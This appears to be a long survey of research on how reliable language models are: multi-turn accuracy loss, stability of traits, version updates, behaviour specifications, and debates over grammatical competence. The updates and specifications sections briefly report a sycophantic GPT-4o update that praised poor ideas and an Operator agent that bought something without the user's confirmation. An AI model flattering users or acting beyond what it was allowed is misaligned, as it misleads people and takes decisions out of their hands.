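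The researchers split each instruction into pieces, and another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, with tasks that included writing code, querying databases, solving school maths problems and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average loss was 39% of the single-message score. The loss varied a good deal. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries, but only from about 92% to 71% on maths. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their score on the original instruction, so the rewording from splitting the instructions explains little of the loss.

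Laban and colleagues then separated loss of ability from loss of reliability. If S is the set of scores from the ten runs of one instruction, and P₉₀ and P₁₀ are its 90th and 10th percentiles, they define

aptitude = P₉₀(S)

unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

Aptitude is roughly a model's score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its scores in good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. When the instructions were split, the same model with the same instruction scored about 50 points lower in a bad run than in a good one.

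These definitions exaggerate the contrast. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, scored 100 or 0. Two successes in ten runs are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100, so if a model drops from ten successes to two, its aptitude stays the same while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. In one sense the model can still do the task, but a user who has only one conversation has gone from certain success to an 80% chance of failure. The drop in the average score is a more useful figure for her.

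That drop may be even larger for real users. The conference version of the paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), points out that the model gets a new attempt with each message and is scored on its best one. A real user with five different answers doesn't know which is right. The simulated user also never changed the request and always supplied all the information the model needed.

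According to Laban and colleagues, models tend to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that answer after new information has undermined it. Lowering the temperature hardly helps in conversations. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in conversations it stayed at around 30. Even then, a small early difference can grow from one reply to the next.

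*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from a lack of capability, and that a method designed to close this gap reduces the loss significantly. One result from the original study suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When the simulated user repeated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93% when the model received the complete instruction at the outset. About half of the loss remained even though the last message contained the whole request. An unclear request is unlikely to explain this, so the earlier exchange itself seems to do some harm.

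### Conversations with newer models

When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers recommend starting a new chat, ideally opening it with the model's own summary of all the requests so far.

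Real users also revise what they have said. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones ("New York" becomes "Brooklyn") and moves from one task to a related one. Each kind of change happens twice. By the last message, the task is always the original benchmark problem, so the original answer key still applies. The table gives accuracy for four of the nine models on school maths and software repairs.

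| Model | Maths, one message | Maths, changing request | Software, one message | Software, changing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 82.0% | 86% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% | 78.5% | 76% | 76% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5% | 79.5% | 84% | 0% |

Models that solve nearly every school maths problem in one message fail about a fifth of them after six changes. Three of the four models lose little or nothing on software tasks, which most people would consider harder, so a user could hardly have guessed this pattern. With only 50 software tasks, a difference of six points is three tasks.

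Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through files, and timed out. They raised the allowance to 200 for two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, because those hit the limit more readily. Zeros such as Grok's therefore show that an agent can waste its tool calls when a request keeps changing, but not that it could never have finished the repair.

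Many assistants look things up before they answer, but they can still become less reliable when a question's clues are spread over a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on questions that require several facts. Each answer was scored from 0 to 100 by how far its words overlapped with the correct one. Spreading out the clues lowered the average score by 11.7%. Unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9.

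Part of this loss comes from the search and not from the model. With keyword search, listing all the clues in one message lowered the score by 11.7 points, compared with 6.5 points in a full conversation, where the system could search again after each clue. But even when the search had found every relevant passage for both the complete question and the conversation, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

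One model in the study, Google's Gemma 4, lost only 0.7 points on average in conversation, but its unreliability nearly doubled. A person asking it one question would find the result much harder to predict, which a comparison of averages would not show.

Not every decline over a conversation is evidence of this effect. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, but follow-ups are different questions and may be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, but warns that this does not isolate an effect of the conversation itself, partly because the model that judged the answers could not see evidence gathered earlier. Whatever the cause, a patient who judges later answers by the quality of the first will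 expect too much of them.

In long pieces of work, a later request can also spoil something that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six mostly older models over eight rounds of changes to a program. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it.

In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), where models build and then revise a user interface, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9% of individual steps but only 37.3% of complete five-step sessions. If failures were independent, it would have passed only about 23% of sessions, so the failures cluster in certain sessions. This may be because some tasks are harder throughout, or because an early fault damages the later steps. Starting again would help only if early faults are the cause.

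### Traits and attitudes to risk

Users could predict much more if models had stable traits. A user who knew a model was cautious could expect it to be cautious on a task she had never given it, just as an employer expects a careful bookkeeper to be careful with the keys.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, offered a way to check this without assuming anything about a model's inner life. They treat a trait as a score for a stretch of behaviour, such as the percentage of questions answered truthfully. A trait is *stationary* if the distribution of scores stays the same from one stretch of a dialogue to the next. It is *reflective* if the expected score in the next stretch equals the score in the one before, so the model mirrors the earlier dialogue.

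To tell the two apart, the researchers began dialogues with made-up exchanges, some with truthful answers and some with false ones, and then asked new multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's tendency to give harmful answers stayed about the same whatever came before, but the earlier answers did affect its truthfulness. After ten exchanges with many false answers, its average truthfulness changed little but its scores varied more, and after longer runs of false answers it began to imitate them. The weaker models' average truthfulness did not shift in this way. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

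These models are all old now, and few users deliberately fill a conversation with falsehoods. The distinction is still useful because it shows that one trait can stay steady in a dialogue while another changes, and that a more capable model is not necessarily steadier.

A July 2026 study looked for stability across different kinds of work. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, assigning patients to levels of urgency, and dividing money between safer and riskier assets. In each task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and also made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). They then fitted a curve E(x) for the expected decision at each level of perceived danger x, rescaled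 to run from 0 to 1, and took the area under it as the model's attitude to risk:

R = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

The measure is meant to distinguish a model that takes risks it has detected from one that fails to detect them. A low R means a model acts cautiously relative to the danger it reports.

Five of the six models kept the same order relative to one another in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues treat it as a single exception to a general rule, but they identified it after seeing the results, and a user choosing a model doesn't know in advance which one will be the exception. With all six included, the order in the drone task had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the order in the other two (1 is perfect agreement), which could easily be due to chance. A hospital that ruled out Grok 4 because it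 was aggressive with the drone would have ruled out the model that was most cautious with patients.

At similar levels of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice in almost every trial, while Grok 4 did so in 66% of triage trials. That variation may have been a warning sign. Perhaps a model whose choices vary within a task is also less likely to keep its place between tasks, although one model is very little evidence.

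Another reason the drone task is the weakest of the three is that the models rated the danger after each flight. Their ratings could therefore partly reflect how the flight turned out, not just the belief that guided the steering.

Even if the models' ranking were perfectly stable, it would support only a limited prediction. A user who knew that model A was more cautious than model B in finance could expect the same in triage, but she could not tell how large the difference would be, because both the decision thresholds and the models' sensitivity to rising danger shifted between tasks. The six models also occupied a narrow part of the human range, so neighbours in the ranking may behave almost alike. The ranking does not measure whether decisions are right, and a cautious model will still send a patient home if it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

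### Updates

The same product name can cover several versions of a model, and the company usually decides when users move from one to the next. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become sycophantic, praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, and later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not specifically measured sycophancy. During those days, people who had learned to treat the model's approval as a modest sign of quality could no longer rely on it.

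In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users protested. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others had built work routines around the model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. For the users who protested, GPT-5's better average performance did not make up for losing a model whose manner they knew.

Answers can also get worse without anyone intending a change. In September 2025 Anthropic traced several weeks of degraded responses from Claude to three bugs in the systems that deliver the model to users. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The bugs affected only some requests, so one user could see a clear decline while another saw none.

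Individual users cannot easily detect such changes. If a model's success rate on someone's usual requests drops from 80% to 70%, she should expect three failures in her next ten requests instead of two, and ordinary variation between runs often produces differences of that size. The sycophantic update was easy to notice because it changed the tone of nearly every answer. A modest rise in errors could do more damage but would be much harder to notice.

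Published test scores give users only limited help in tracking changes between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, a page of safety results, compares the model with a version labelled "GPT-5.5-Instant June Update", so even a full model name no longer identifies a single fixed version. OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier reports are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and data sets change over time. Users can compare the versions shown side by side on the page, but the difference between a new score and one from an earlier report is not a reliable measure of progress.

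### Behaviour specifications

Some companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These might give users a more reliable basis for trust than their own experience, since a stated rule can outlast a particular version of the model. In Lee and See's terms for trust in machines, these documents are evidence of a model's purpose, but they are evidence of its performance only if the model follows them.

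In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) compared such documents across eight families of models. Two readers matched the companies' statements to pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious. OpenAI's documents most often described a model that is obedient, careful and a follower rather than a leader, while Anthropic's most often described one that is kind, genuine and transparent. Across all the companies, the most frequent traits included knowledgeable, competent and obedient. These shared traits do little to help anyone choose between models or anticipate a failure, because any company would aim to build a knowledgeable model.

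The statements also differ in kind. OpenAI's "chain of command" is a rule about whose instructions take priority, so users can learn from it which behaviour the company will regard as a fault. Meta's documents cite a measured honesty rate of 89.1%, from which users can estimate how often to expect a fault under the conditions of the test. The evidence for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, includes the slogan "Ask Qwen, know more", from which users can't infer anything about the models' behaviour.

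Prama and colleagues also asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits and compared the results with known failures. They found that invented facts undermine the models' self-ratings for precision, sycophancy complicates those for kindness, and agents' failures contradict those for obedience. The self-ratings add little evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, training shapes both how a model behaves and how it describes itself. The failures are more informative. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought something without asking, was supposed to get the user's confirmation first.

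A specification did not allow users to foresee either failure, but it did make the company's response easier to predict. Anyone who had read the Model Spec could tell that the flattery was a defect rather than a new design, and could reasonably expect OpenAI to remove it. A specification seems to be a better guide to what a company will try to correct than to what its model will do in the next conversation.

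### Whether a repair has to break habits

If people adapt to a model's faults, fixing those faults disrupts their adaptations. The British cook whose model always used American pints learned to add a fifth. Suppose an update teaches the model to recognise British recipes. It now gives the correct 568 millilitres for a pint, but she still adds a fifth out of habit and uses about 680 millilitres. Her measurement is about as far off as if she had never noticed the old fault, but now it is too large instead of too small.

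Improving a model therefore breaks some users' habits, but freezing every model to spare them the adjustment would not be worthwhile. New users, who never learned to work around a fault, benefit from its repair at once. If the fault is dangerous, such as wrong advice about a drug, even users who had learned to work around it should prefer the repair.

But the argument justifies only the change that the repair requires. It does not justify altering the model's tone, length of answers and handling of unrelated tasks in the same update, or making the change without telling users. If the company had told the cook that the conversion had changed, she could have dropped her correction the same day. Keeping both versions available for a period would also let people who depend on a model test their routines before they switch, and OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o suggests that this was possible at least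 for paying subscribers.

Keeping an old version available would not have prevented Anthropic's bugs, which arose in the systems around the model. The changes they caused repaired nothing, so the objection does not excuse them. Such bugs also limit what a promise of a fixed version can offer, because users depend on the whole service, not just the model.

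## Linguistic competence and what unstable answers show about it

A model may call a sentence grammatical the first time a user asks about it and ungrammatical the next. Some linguists conclude that such a model has never learned the grammar. Others reply that asking a model questions is a poor way to find out what it has learned. The dispute matters because the argument for testing language models assumes that their knowledge of language is uneven.

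### Two distinctions

Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), distinguished linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. Suppose a tired newsreader says "the results of the vote is in" and winces when she hears the recording. She made an error of performance, because her competence still includes knowing which verb the sentence needs. Linguists can't observe competence directly, so they infer it from performance, often by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds right.

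Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divide competence into two kinds. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as word order and verb agreement. A model that writes "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" makes a formal error. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires knowing facts and understanding what other people mean. The instruction "Stand the three-metre ladder upright in the two-metre cupboard" is grammatical, but a model that writes it has failed functionally because the ladder would not fit. Mahowald and colleagues think that models have largely achieved formal competence but not functional competence.

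The dispute over unstable answers is mainly about formal competence.

### How the inference runs

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, argue from unstable answers to missing competence. Their reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. Anyone who has learned a rule of a language applies it wherever it holds and recognises sentences that break it.
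2. A person who knows the rule will therefore give the right answer about a sentence every time she hears the question.
3. People sometimes waver because they are tired or distracted, or because they press the wrong key, but nothing of the kind affects a language model.
4. A model that knew the rule would therefore answer at least as steadily as people do.
5. Models answer less steadily than people, so they do not know the rule.

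Instability is evidence about a model's linguistic competence, even apart from accuracy. A model that always gave the same wrong answer could be following a mistaken rule, but Dentella and colleagues see no sign of any rule, right or wrong, in answers that keep changing.

The inference also relies on an assumption missing from the five steps, that a model's answer to a question about grammar depends almost entirely on its knowledge of grammar. Most of the replies dispute this assumption.

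### Three models and 80 people

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the version of ChatGPT then available. They used 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight constructions, and half of the sentences were grammatical. The constructions were agreement with a nearby plural noun, pronouns, nested clauses, comparisons, superfluous pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative, the order of adjectives and the order of adverbs. Some of the faults are hard for anyone to spot. For example, "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it compares.

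Each model received each sentence ten times, in random order, after the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" This gave 800 answers per model. All three models were right slightly more often than chance and answered "yes" too often. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two, because exactly half the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
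|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

A program that always answered "yes" would score 50% overall, so text-davinci-003's excellent result on grammatical sentences mostly reflects its bias toward answering "yes". The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences in only one construction, agreement with a nearby plural. On nested clauses, they performed at chance even on grammatical sentences, despite their tendency to answer "yes".

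Dentella and colleagues measured stability by counting oscillations and deviations. An *oscillation* is an answer that differs from the model's previous answer about the same sentence. The models oscillated on roughly 22% of repetitions. A *deviation* is an answer that differs from the one the model gives more often for that sentence. The models averaged 1.84 deviations in ten repetitions, out of a possible five. When text-davinci-002 judged ungrammatical sentences, its last answer did not help to predict its next one.

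For comparison, 80 native speakers of English answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. They were not significantly more accurate or stable than the models on grammatical sentences, but they were much more accurate and stable on ungrammatical ones. Unlike the models, they also became more accurate and stable as the sentences were repeated.

The comparison was not quite even. Each person saw only one construction, in ten sentences repeated ten times each, while the models were given all eight constructions in shuffled order. A person who has read 50 sentences of the same type may have worked out what the test is about and may remember her earlier answers. Some of the consistency in people's answers could come from practice with the test rather than knowledge of English.

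### What the random draw explains

The models ran on their default settings, so each answer was partly random. If a model gives "yes" a fixed probability of seven in eight for some sentence, it will change its answer on about 22% of repetitions, as these models did, even though its scores for "yes" and "no" stay the same. The third step of the argument therefore looks wrong. Language models do not get tired, but random sampling can spoil an answer much as a slip of the finger can.

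Dentella and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that randomness in a reliable system should affect only how it phrases an answer, not whether the answer is "yes" or "no". That is a sensible requirement for a product, but failing to meet it is weaker evidence about what the model knows, because the random draw happens after the model has computed its scores. Frequent changes do show that the scores did not clearly favour one answer, but this could be because the model had a poor grasp of either the grammar or the question.

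Chance variation in the answers cannot explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues replaced each set of ten answers with the more frequent one, which removes most of the effect of chance, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85%. Accuracy rose on grammatical sentences and fell on ungrammatical ones. The variation had partly hidden the bias toward "yes", because some of the less frequent answers correctly rejected ungrammatical sentences.

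### ChatGPT-4 against the same people

In September 2023 the same team tested two larger or newer systems, Google's Bard and ChatGPT-4, on the four constructions on which the earlier models had done worst. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) reports that Bard did about as well as the earlier ChatGPT and that ChatGPT-4 did much better than both.

ChatGPT-4 answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, and people answered 76.1% correctly. The model was right about 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it was right about roughly 67% of the ungrammatical ones. People did worse than the model on the grammatical sentences and better on the ungrammatical ones. The model changed its answer on 12.5% of repetitions and people changed theirs on 9.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. The model averaged 1.03 deviations per ten answers and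 people averaged 0.81, which was not a significant difference overall.

Dentella and colleagues take the remaining instability as a sign that ChatGPT-4 still lacks the relevant grammar, which seems too strong. People changed their answers almost as often, and nobody concludes that they don't know English. Random sampling can also change a model's answers, so the difference of about three percentage points doesn't show that the model lacks the grammar. Its weaker result on ungrammatical sentences is better evidence. Even that result may overstate the model's ability, since the test sentences were already public and could have been in its training data.

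### Newer models

These results are for models from 2022 and 2023 and should not be used as estimates for current ones. Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 have used related tasks. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, asked models to mark answers against 76 yes-or-no criteria, three times each. With a reference answer in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed a verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 changed theirs on 1.3% to 5.3% of the criteria. Without the reference answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.9%. These models were more consistent than the 2023 models were on grammar, but it is easier to be consistent when marking an answer against a reference.

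Wording and answer format still affect models' answers. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked eight models to judge what happened in short stories, varying the term in the question, for example "right" or "wrong". Models changed their judgement in 27% of cases when they had to choose a label, but in only 8% when they answered in a free sentence. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), however, asked for one-word answers because models had done better with them in an earlier version of its comprehension test. So testers cannot assume that one format suits every task.

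### Probabilities as an alternative to questions

The main reply to Dentella and colleagues is that, to answer a question about grammar, a model must have learned the grammar, what "grammatically correct" means, and how to report a judgement. Many fluent speakers follow grammatical rules that they could not explain. Similarly, a model could learn the same grammar and still be unable to answer if its training data never included the word "grammatical".

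Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model questions with reading its probabilities directly. For example, one can read the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". If the model has learned the agreement rule, it should give "are" the higher probability. One can also quote the same words in a prompt and ask the model which word is likely to come next. A model that reported its own probabilities perfectly would give the same result both ways.

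Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words, and judge the grammar of sentences shown alone or in pairs. Using the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking questions. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Models also judged grammar more accurately when a question showed both sentences instead of one.

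On this evidence, Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the rule. They suggest that competence lies in the model's probabilities and performance in its answers to prompts, if the distinction applies to language models at all.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argued in 2023 that a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, but that extra time does not help a language model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy answer that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. Later reasoning models support Hu and Levy's position on this point.

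### The same sentences again

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied the direct method to the original 80 sentences. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, forming a minimal pair. For most constructions, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs. The exception was nested clauses, where people had also done slightly worse than chance, at 47.1%.

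The probabilities also matched finer differences between the human answers. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so an unlikely sentence has high surprisal. The lower a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the more people had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. The same models scored close to chance when they had to answer the question.

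In their reply, Hu and colleagues also question the answer key. Some people had accepted every sentence in the pronoun test, including those that used "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers now do. 43% had also accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which were wrong according to the key. Dentella and colleagues had attributed human mistakes mainly to lapses such as fatigue, and partly to variation between speakers, but Hu and colleagues think a large part of them comes from real disagreement about English.

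Finally, they gave the models the same instructions as the people, who could choose only between "correct" and "not correct". The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, even when graded with the disputed answer key. But text-davinci-003 still scored near chance after losing this bias, so the wording of the question cannot explain all its errors.

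The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that the negative findings of 2023 need strong qualification in light of these results. That is true for accuracy and bias, but the reply contains no new measurement of stability. Comparing probabilities could hardly provide one, because a model assigns a sentence the same probability every time, apart from rounding. The method therefore hides unstable answers and doesn't explain them.

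Confusion about the question does not explain every failure either. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gave models an explanation of the relevant rule before asking for a judgement. The models still got some cases involving restrictions on how English and Chinese form questions wrong. If they had only been unsure what the tester wanted, the explanation should have helped more.

### Whether a test for people must suit models

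In their follow-up study, Dentella and colleagues object to using probabilities. They write that a probability is a number, and that people interpret a low one as a sign of bad grammar. A low probability therefore doesn't show whether the model recognises the sentence as wrong. They also see a paradox in calling models human-like while rejecting a test that works well for humans. If every test that a model fails is judged unsuitable, no result could count against the model.

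The paradox is a problem for the claim that models handle language just as people do, but it is less of a problem for the narrower claim that a model has learned certain rules of English. Someone can know that a two-year-old uses plurals correctly without expecting her to answer questions about them. A model that preferred the ungrammatical sentence in most minimal pairs would fail the direct test, and the models did do badly on nested clauses, so the worry that no test could count against models is exaggerated.

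### Whether probabilities measure grammar

Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that a sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". This raises the question of what we can learn about grammar by comparing probabilities.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message m and puts it into words, either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then the sum over all the ways it could have arisen:

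P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Let ε be the small chance of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. For a correct sentence s and a version s′ of it with one error, their assumptions give approximately

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε / K)(1 − ε) P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. If both sentences express the same message, the message's probability cancels out and the comparison depends only on the error, which is why minimal pairs can be informative.

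The comparison can mislead when the two sentences express different messages. If K/ε is 1,000 and one message is 10,000 times as common as another, the ungrammatical version of the common message will be ten times as probable as the grammatical version of the rare one. Something like this happened with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. People rarely write about several moons, and the model gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

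In 2024 Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued that if probability reflects grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without comparing them in pairs, since people can judge a sentence on its own. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues predicted that no such threshold would exist, because the messages sentences convey differ so much in probability. They tested this and two related predictions on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, and all three held. Within pairs, differences in probability also correlated with differences in human judgements.

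Leivada, Montero and colleagues responded with an experiment in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, first published in September 2025. They took 50 ordinary sentences and changed the ending of each in four ways. In one sentence, John craves a glass of cold water, and the changed versions have him crave cold beer, "water cold", cold tears or cold laptops. Only "water cold" breaks a rule of English grammar. The researchers reasoned that if surprisal indicated bad grammar, that version should raise surprisal the most.

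In all eight openly available models the study tested, surprisal increased significantly more for cold laptops than for "water cold". For cold tears, the increase was about the same as for "water cold" in seven models and larger in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal as a test of grammar to inferring from a grimace that a dish is too salty, when too much oregano would cause the same grimace.

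This is good evidence against treating a high surprisal as a sign of bad grammar when nothing else is known about the sentence. But Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' account also predicts it, since people rarely write about a glass of cold laptops. In the pairs that kept the message the same, all eight models gave "cold water" a higher average probability than "water cold". Leivada and colleagues accept that models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed text to a good degree, and they criticise Chomsky for suggesting otherwise. But they deny that this shows knowledge of a rule. A model may give "water cold" a low probability just because the phrase is a poor match for its training data. Probabilities alone cannot settle whether the model knows a rule, which is one reason researchers also examine and alter the inside of models.

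The experiment's designers acknowledge two limits. They tested only one kind of grammatical error, and the reversed word order is normal in Spanish, which could have raised the probability of "water cold" in models trained on several languages.

Leivada and colleagues also comment on a replication, by Adele Goldberg and colleagues, of a related study in which people had understood short texts better than models. In the replication, the gap closed when people could no longer reread the text. Leivada and colleagues consider this restriction unfair because models have no such limits on memory. Whether or not it is fair, a gap that depends on rereading is weak evidence about how well people or models know the language.

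### Critics of the standard itself

Both sides so far assume that there is a grammar for a model to know or not know. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, rejects this assumption. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, a rule is a very frequent pattern and an exception is a rare one. He argues that critics who fault models for confusing what is correct with what is likely are applying the standards of one contested theory, and that the models' success in producing language counts against that theory.

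Borchmann is right that the term "competence" brings in theoretical assumptions. If grammar is only frequency, the gap between probability and grammaticality that troubles Leivada and colleagues is not a defect. But his argument does not excuse a model that answers both "yes" and "no" to the same question, because those answers contradict each other under any theory of grammar. Mańczak tests a theory by whether one can use it to build what it describes. That test favours the models only as writers, because it does not measure how well they judge what others have written.

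### Writing a sentence and judging one

Users of a chat assistant see only its answers, and researchers often cannot look up the probabilities behind them either. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped letting people look up arbitrary probabilities in one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

Suppose a Portuguese engineer asks a model to write a job application in English. The model generates the letter from its probabilities, so the minimal-pair results apply fairly directly. They suggest that ungrammatical sentences will be rare, and Dentella and colleagues agree that models mostly write grammatically.

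If she writes the letter herself and asks the model whether each sentence is correct, good minimal-pair scores should not reassure her much, because she depends on the model's answers. A bias towards "yes" would be especially harmful because it would leave her mistakes in the letter. At text-davinci-003's rate, the model would have approved about five in six of her ungrammatical sentences. A current model should do far better, but she can't infer how much better from the quality of its prose.

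The cause of an unstable answer matters to her only because it affects the remedy. If the random draw is to blame, she can ask several times and take the majority answer. That would not have fixed the bias in the models of 2023, whose majority answers were more biased than their single ones. She has more reason to show the model two versions and ask which is better, since Hu and Levy found that this raised the accuracy of every model that did better than chance. She could also ask the model to rewrite the sentence, which relies on its ability to write rather than to judge.

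The premise that models have uneven competence therefore needs some qualification. In these studies, models' formal competence looks fairly solid when they write, but less so when they answer questions about grammar. None of the studies tests whether what a model writes is true. The engineer's letter may misstate the visa rules even if its English is perfect. Borchmann himself says that language models are imperfect because they "only model language".

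## What people expect from a fluent speaker

A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station usually follows his directions, though she doesn't know how he learned the way or whether his earlier directions were right. She trusts him because he speaks her language and seems to be answering her question. The philosophers David Lewis and H. P. Grice tried to explain why this trust is normally reasonable. Part of their explanation also applies to language models, but people's predictions about models often go wrong where it doesn't apply.

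### Truthfulness and trust as a convention

English speakers could have used "left" for the opposite direction, and the word is useful only because they all use it the same way. Lewis built a theory of language on this observation in "Languages and Language", a paper in Keith Gunderson's collection *Language, Mind, and Knowledge* (1975). He treats a language L as a function that pairs sentences with meanings, and argues that L is the language of a particular community because people there are truthful and trusting in L. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful in L means uttering a sentence only if one believes it is true in L, and being trusting in L means believing that the sentences one hears are true in L.

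On Lewis's account, this regularity is a convention if it meets six conditions:

1. Everyone, or nearly everyone, is truthful and trusting in L.
2. Everyone believes that the others are.
3. This belief gives each person a good reason to be truthful and trusting as well.
4. People would rather that everyone conformed than that all but one did.
5. Some other regularity, such as using a different language, would have worked too.
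6. All this is common knowledge, so people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

Consistent use of words supports trust because speaker and listener each have reason to follow a word's usual meaning when the other does. A stranger directing a visitor to the station has to use "left" as she will understand it, and she will find the station only if she takes the word as he means it. If half the town used "left" to mean right, hearing the word would not help her, and he would have little reason to choose it over "right".

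Lewis required only truthfulness in his earlier book *Convention* (1969), and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether he had any good reason to add trust later. Perhaps he did not, since a listener who expects speakers to say only what is true will believe them anyway. Her trust then depends entirely on what she expects of the speaker, and good English gives her no further reason to believe a sentence.

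*Do We Need Conventions?* makes a more sweeping criticism, arguing that Lewis's account explains nothing interesting about how people normally speak. It allows that the account may apply to unusual situations where communication might be a problem. The objection has some force, because hardly anyone thinks about common knowledge when asking for directions. But talking to a machine may be one of those unusual situations, at least for people who don't yet know what to expect from it.

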